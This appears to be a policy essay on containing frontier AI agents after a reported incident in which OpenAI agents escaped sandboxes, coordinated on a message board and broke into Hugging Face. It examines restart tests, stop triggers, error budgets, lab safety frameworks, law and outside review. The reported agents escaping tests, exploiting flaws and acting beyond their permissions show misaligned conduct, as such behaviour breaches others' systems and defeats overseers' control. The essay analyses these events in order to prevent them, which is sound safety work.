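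OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxing alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes combining sandboxing with alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block actions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the July intrusion showed that isolated environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. By that standard, a case for restarting would be incomplete if it showed only that the sandbox was secure.

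Lifting restrictions in stages limits how much can go wrong if the safety case is mistaken. After July, OpenAI restored a limited way to run code, reviewed workloads individually, and used smaller runs to gather evidence while it held back the largest one. This let research that was probably safe resume before the hardest repairs were finished. However, after two months without a reported escape, a model got out while trying to identify a blogger. A lab's judgment of which tasks are safe enough to restore early may not match how easily its agents can escape from them.

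The number of escapes a stage could produce also depends on how much larger it is than the one before. After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is about 3%, so a next stage of 1,000 runs could produce up to 30 escapes. If those 1,000 runs are also clean, the bound falls to 0.3%, but a next stage of 10,000 runs could again produce up to 30. If each stage is only twice as large as the one before, it could produce up to 6. In practice the lab would stop at the first escape it noticed, so it can take larger steps if it detects escapes quickly and has tested its emergency stop. It could also include a few high-risk workloads in an early stage, under close observation, to gather some evidence about them.

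### Error budgets

Teams that run large online services also must decide when to resume taking risks after a failure. Many use an *error budget*, a method that Google's engineers made popular. The team sets a target, such as keeping the service working 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the error budget. While some of it remains, developers can release new features. Once outages have used it up, they release only urgent fixes until the service meets its target again.

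The rule saves the team from arguing about each release under pressure. It also discourages too much caution, because a team that never uses its budget could probably release faster.

Error budgets suit frequent, mild failures, but serious escapes are rare and severe. Suppose a lab sets a target of one serious escape every ten years. A single escape would use up 520 weeks of budget, and no lab would stop for that long. Until an escape happened, the measurements would show very little about whether the lab was meeting its target. A lab that averaged one escape a year, ten times its target, would have a 78% chance of getting through a quarter without one, compared with 98% for a lab on target. The two cases also differ ethically, because customers of an online service know that it will sometimes be down, but Hugging Face had not agreed to allow OpenAI a budget of break-ins.

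The method works better for drills. A lab could stage 200 escapes a month and require its systems to detect and stop at least 198 of them within five minutes. After the third miss, the lab would pause the riskier workloads until engineers repaired the fault. Drills like these might have exposed the broken automatic stop before September 20, because a detected escape that kept running would have counted as a miss.

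The lab would have to make the drills harder as its models improved. Otherwise, it could stay within budget by rehearsing escapes it already knew how to catch. It should not count blocked real attempts against the budget, since that would penalize it for improving its monitor. An increase in blocked attempts might mean that agents are trying more often, or only that the monitor has become better at noticing them.

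### Lifting too early and too late

A lab that wants to resume work can choose the restart test it is likely to pass first, or repeat a test until it passes. If the true escape rate is 1% per trial, an exercise with 100 trials has a 37% chance of showing no escapes. If the lab runs three such exercises and counts only the best, that chance rises to 75%. To prevent both problems, the lab should choose the test and the number of trials in advance and, if nothing has changed between exercises, count all the trials together. After a repair, it should restart the count from zero.

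Commercial pressure makes these mistakes more likely because managers can see which run is late and which rival has just released a model, but not the escape that the lockdown prevented. A quick restart doesn't prove that managers gave in to this pressure, though. OpenAI's six days in September could have been long enough if its agents had enough computing power to search the environments thoroughly, and the number of services in which they found flaws suggests that they searched extensively.

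Keeping a restriction too long attracts less attention than lifting it too early. A rule that slows research by 3% and no longer prevents anything costs $6 million a week in the earlier example, or $312 million a year. It may survive because nobody wants to be the person who removed a safeguard just before an escape. A period without escapes also seems to justify every rule in force, including any that had no effect.

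A lab can test whether a rule is still needed by copying the environment, isolating the copy, removing the rule from it, and having a red team attack both versions. This is better than counting how often the rule has blocked something, because a backup network filter may block nothing for a year while the first filter works, then be essential on the day the first one fails. If the agents do no better without the rule, even when the lab switches off other safeguards one at a time, the rule is probably unnecessary. A clean result from this test has the same statistical limits as any other, so the lab needs many more trials to justify removing a filter than to justify dropping a required form.

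### Expiry dates and triggers for new restrictions

If a rule has an expiry date, the lab has to review it by then, and renews it if there is evidence that it still prevents enough harm to justify the slowdown. It is harder to decide what should happen if the evidence is unclear or nobody does the review.

Whether to lift a restriction depends on the expected harm from lifting it too early and the research lost by keeping it too long. In the earlier example, closing the indirect routes to the internet cost $6 million a week in lost research and avoided $15 million of expected harm. Suppose other safeguards have changed since then, and the lab is no longer sure the restriction does anything. It should keep the restriction if there is more than a 40% chance that it still works as well as before (6 divided by 15). If the average loss were $10 billion, the threshold would be 4%. So a network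 restriction should normally stay in force until somebody shows it is unnecessary.

A complete stop, by contrast, delays so much research that it should expire within days unless managers renew it, and they should have to say what they expect to learn in the extra time. Approval rules fall in between, and a lab could let them lapse by default after a month or two. OpenAI's ban on internet access in frontier training has a condition for lifting it but, so far, no review date. Setting one would only oblige the company to explain periodically which safeguards are still missing, not to end the ban.

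Lifting a restriction is less risky if the lab can reimpose it quickly. To do so, the lab has to decide in advance which events will bring the restriction back, which workloads it will cover, and how fast it will take effect. The July case suggests halting a workload after any unauthorized connection or communication between agents. Under that rule, the warning signs that staff saw in late May and on June 27 would each have stopped a run well before the attack on Hugging Face. Other triggers could be a failed stop drill, a false assumption in the safety case, or the arrival of a model more capable than the ones the lab tested.

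Triggers will sometimes halt harmless work, but a brief halt costs little compared with a failure. If a run is worth $20 million a week, stopping it for six hours costs about $700,000. If a failure costs $1 billion on average, the halt is worthwhile when it has more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of preventing one. However, ten false alarms a week would leave the run idle for more than a third of the time. Frequent false alarms might also lead staff to assume that every alarm is false, so the lab should fix a trigger that often goes off without cause.

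If investigators don't know how an agent got out, the lab should first halt every workload that shares the agent's network or services. Once investigators find the route, the lab can release the workloads that never had access to it. The others should have to pass their restart tests again, because the escape showed that passing the first time was not enough.

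## Who decides, and what labs have promised

The effect of rules for stopping and restarting work depends on who applies them. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using the package server to move into the research network but advised letting the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since given its staff firmer instructions about when to stop, but has said less about who may approve a restart.

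### The chain of decisions at OpenAI

Some of the first decisions are now automated. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's monitoring alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. For other severe alerts, anyone the system pages may end the experiment. Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that the alert is false.

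This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened in June. The rule does not cover disagreements, such as when researchers think an alert is false and security staff are unsure. The word "conclusively" suggests that whoever is unsure should prevail, but an explicit rule would be easier for a tired employee to apply at 3 a.m.

OpenAI has a formal process for larger decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, assesses how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether the safeguards are adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

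The advisory group therefore cannot overrule the leadership. The committee has more power, at least over releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. But the July failure happened during an internal test, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. The committee's known role came afterward, when it oversaw the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

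It is less clear who can approve a restart. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI listed "decision rights", including who approves restoring a system, among the things it still had to clarify. By then it had restored many workloads, and two days later it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said new safety and security requirements were in place but did not name the person or group that had decided they were sufficient.

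Zinner notes that in August OpenAI promised clearer rules about "who can stop a run or approve restarting it." On September 20, staff took hours to end a run that should have stopped automatically, and their confusion suggests that the rules on who can stop a run were still unfinished. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Resuming a paused training run does not move the model to a new stage, so these reviews may not apply.

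OpenAI has been more specific about disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag a suspected incident. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Employees who wanted an incident disclosed but were overruled could appeal to senior leadership, and by November such disputes went to the Safety Advisory Group. Engineers who think a run is restarting too early need a similar way to appeal at least as much, because a second escape does more damage than a late disclosure.

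OpenAI has also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biology and cybersecurity work into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers the favorable interpretation that a central team's warnings can be ignored, while analysts who sit with the engineers can influence the design. That helps with prevention, but it helps less with decisions about restarting, because the analysts may now answer to the managers whose run is late.

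### What the labs' own policies promise

Most large AI developers have published a policy on dangerous capabilities. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Companies wrote these policies mainly to decide when a model was too dangerous to release or valuable enough to need stronger security, so they are poorly suited to handling a model that escapes during an internal test.

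OpenAI's Preparedness Framework restricts internal work, but only in response to what a model can do. If a model under development reaches a critical capability, OpenAI must reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The April 2025 version also calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. However, OpenAI did not designate any model as critical until Astra, weeks after the intrusion into Hugging Face. Neither model involved had triggered the rule, so OpenAI had to improvise much of its July lockdown.

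The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must say publicly that it is making the adjustment. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and said the new version would combine its safeguards for training and deployment and reflect the environments in which models operate.

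OpenAI's November 18 account of how it manages frontier risk addresses containment more directly, covering offline training, monitoring and red-teaming. The company says it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards. It accepts that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but sets no limit on the delay.

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. TIME reported at the time that the company now said it would delay development if it both led the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing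 ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

The condition about leading the race could be hard to apply, because the top companies are so close that they may disagree about which of them is ahead. After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused cybersecurity evaluations and some RL environments over the summer, and in November it delayed its next pretraining run. But without a promise, a company can choose the terms of each pause, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether it paused too little.

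The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case for Google's internal governance bodies to review. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extends this review to large-scale use inside the company. The framework is therefore more relevant to a lockdown than a policy covering only releases, although the trigger is again a capability rather than an escape.

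| Policy | Trigger for restricting internal research | Acceptable slowdown | Restart test | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A critical capability | No figure | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Experts may advise, but leadership decides |
| OpenAI, November account | A model reaching the internet pauses that work | No figure | Safety review between stages, not specific to restarts | Outside testing of the most capable models |
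| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | Leading the race while the risk of catastrophe is significant | No figure | None set in advance | Experts review some risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A critical capability level, mainly in AI research | No figure | Safety case accepted inside Google | No outside approval required |

A single figure for acceptable slowdown would not be very useful, because the break-even point depends on how much harm a restriction prevents. A lab could instead commit to a method by stating in advance whether it counts harm to outsiders, who estimates the probability of another escape, and who checks those estimates. The lab could still respond differently to mild and severe failures, but it would be harder to choose convenient assumptions once a run is behind schedule.

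### RAND's security levels

Some labs describe their security using the five-level scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. The levels are based on which attackers a lab could probably stop from stealing its models' weights.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
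| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind's framework recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's second, third or fourth level, depending on what a model can do.

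The levels measure how well a lab prevents theft, not how well it contains its models. Many controls serve both purposes, such as isolating networks and limiting who can access the weights. But an agent starts inside the lab with permission to run code, which makes it more like an insider than an outside thief. A lab could have excellent defenses against foreign spies and still give its agents a package server that can reach the internet.

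The staffing figures are also based on human attackers. In July, about 1,200 agents shared a message board, and within days they were exploiting previously unknown flaws. A team of human hackers that size would be close to the fifth level, although headcount is a poor measure of an agent's skill. A lab that sets its security level with only human attackers in mind may set it too low to contain its own models.

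RAND did not estimate how much each security level would slow research. The first two levels consist largely of good business practice, so they probably slow research little. The higher levels are likely to be much more disruptive, because they restrict who can handle the weights, what software can run near them and how much data can leave the network. Debugging a model or moving it to another cluster involves all three. RAND thought a company could not reach the fifth level without government help.

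No later work has produced a good estimate of the slowdown either. OpenAI's partial figures from August come closest to a measurement, but they combine defenses against escapes with defenses against theft. Anthropic's November delay is also hard to interpret, because better protection of the weights was only one of its purposes.

### What laws and voluntary agreements require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally and from models that evade oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

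California law requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition mainly covers incidents that injure or kill people, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that physically hurts nobody might not count, so developers might not have to report a containment failure like the one OpenAI had in July.

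SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor or anyone's approval to restart. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than the value of an hour of research in the earlier example, where a week is worth $200 million. The penalty may still matter because of the publicity, but a lab would not keep a workload paused because of the sum alone.

In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reports. If the state wins, a judge could decide which safeguards OpenAI needs before it runs certain tests. No published lab policy provides for a judge making that decision.

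The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in several respects. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. They agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable and, with some exceptions, to have independent outside evaluators test it. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The July intrusion seems to fit these categories better than California's, although it is less clear how the rules apply to a research model that a company never puts on the market. The company is also still the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

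OpenAI handles these obligations in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May and said that it covers loss of control, incident response and advice from outside experts, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own decisions. The two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently, so after an escape, staff may have to use one definition to decide whether to notify a government and another to decide which safeguards the model needs.

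In the United States, the main federal agreement on internal safeguards is the voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Until the standards appear, it will be hard to say whether an auditor could object to a restart or would only check that the company followed its own procedures.

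OpenAI has asked for stronger rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control and to support independent assessments. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that the world should start building tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries," according to Fortune. Rules that apply to everyone would also reduce the competitive disadvantage OpenAI faces from its own restrictions, so the company's interests partly coincide with the public's.

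### How much outsiders can see

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On November 16 the company named its first *embedded assessors*, outside researchers who work inside the lab. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols provide for a secure on-site workspace, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods.

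The access is narrower than many researchers had expected. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programs exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

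These limits would matter a lot in a restart decision. In early July, the leaders of the response missed the significance of the agents' message board, which other staff had already seen. An assessor who could interview only approved employees might have missed the warning too. People are most likely to admit in informal conversations and chat logs that they aren't sure a repair worked.

OpenAI says the program is meant to give people a clearer view of how labs evaluate and manage risks. That is valuable, but it doesn't give them a say in whether a run resumes. Zinner points out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang also welcomes outside auditors, and says the unresolved question is whether those auditors get to examine the evidence before the lab decides.

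### Who should approve a restart

The main reason to leave restarts to the lab is that its staff know the systems best, including which services a workload uses, which repairs were hurried, and which alarms are usually false. They can also act overnight, which a government agency would struggle to do. OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and by the next day it was pausing internal work that did not meet its new rules.

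Labs have also shown that they can pause and restart a model sensibly on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after building new evaluations, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring. But handling one pause well did not guarantee that the company would spot the next problem. OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day it began locking down its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion.

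The need for speed is a much better reason to let the lab decide when to stop work than to let it decide when to restart, because a late restart only delays research. Different people can make the two decisions. For example, a lab could let any on-call engineer stop a run but require an outsider's approval to resume it.

The argument from knowledge also has limits. The people who understood the package server best carried out the failed repair in early July, and METR and Redwood Research later found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems. Outsiders usually know less about a system, but they may notice assumptions that its builders have stopped questioning.

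The strongest reason for outside approval is that the lab bears only part of the harm it risks. In the earlier examples, a clean red-teaming exercise still leaves about $80 million a week of expected harm, and the lab bears a fifth of that, or $16 million. Suppose one remaining restriction costs $40 million a week in lost research and prevents nearly all of the harm. The restriction is worth keeping for society as a whole, but the lab would save money by lifting it, even if its managers were honest and had estimated the risk correctly.

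Outsiders also have trouble checking the lab's evidence. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says we can't fully trust AI companies to tell us about the safety of their models, and that their published safety tests may not represent how they use the models internally. A reviewer who sees only a polished summary of a restart test would have the same problem.

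An outside reviewer may be too cautious, because it gets blamed if a run it approved leads to an escape but not for research that never happened. The review board at Los Alamos, for example, took four months or more. Reviewers that the lab hires may instead be too lenient, because a strict one might not get another contract. Each outsider with access to the evidence also adds to the risk that details of unrepaired flaws will leak.

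Government approval also risks arbitrary decisions. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the order as "made in an evening on verbal evidence," and argues that such orders should have a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest them and independent checks. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warns that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. Both are good reasons to define an outside reviewer's powers before the next escape. The same concerns apply to labs, since a restart without a stated threshold or written reasons is just as hard to contest.

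The cost of outside approval depends on how much research has to wait for it. In the example, the clean exercise left a 7.9% chance that an escape route was still open. Suppose an outside reviewer would find 80% of the routes the lab's team had missed, and that any route left open would eventually lead to a failure costing $1 billion. The review then prevents about $63 million of expected harm. If all research waits a week for it, the delay costs $200 million, and the review isn't worthwhile.

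If most of the risk comes from one large run worth $20 million a week, and only that run is paused, the same review justifies a delay of up to about three weeks. So it makes sense to require outside approval only for the few most dangerous workloads, and to give the reviewer a deadline. If the reviewer hasn't decided by then, those workloads should stay paused, but the reviewer should have to explain publicly what evidence is still missing.
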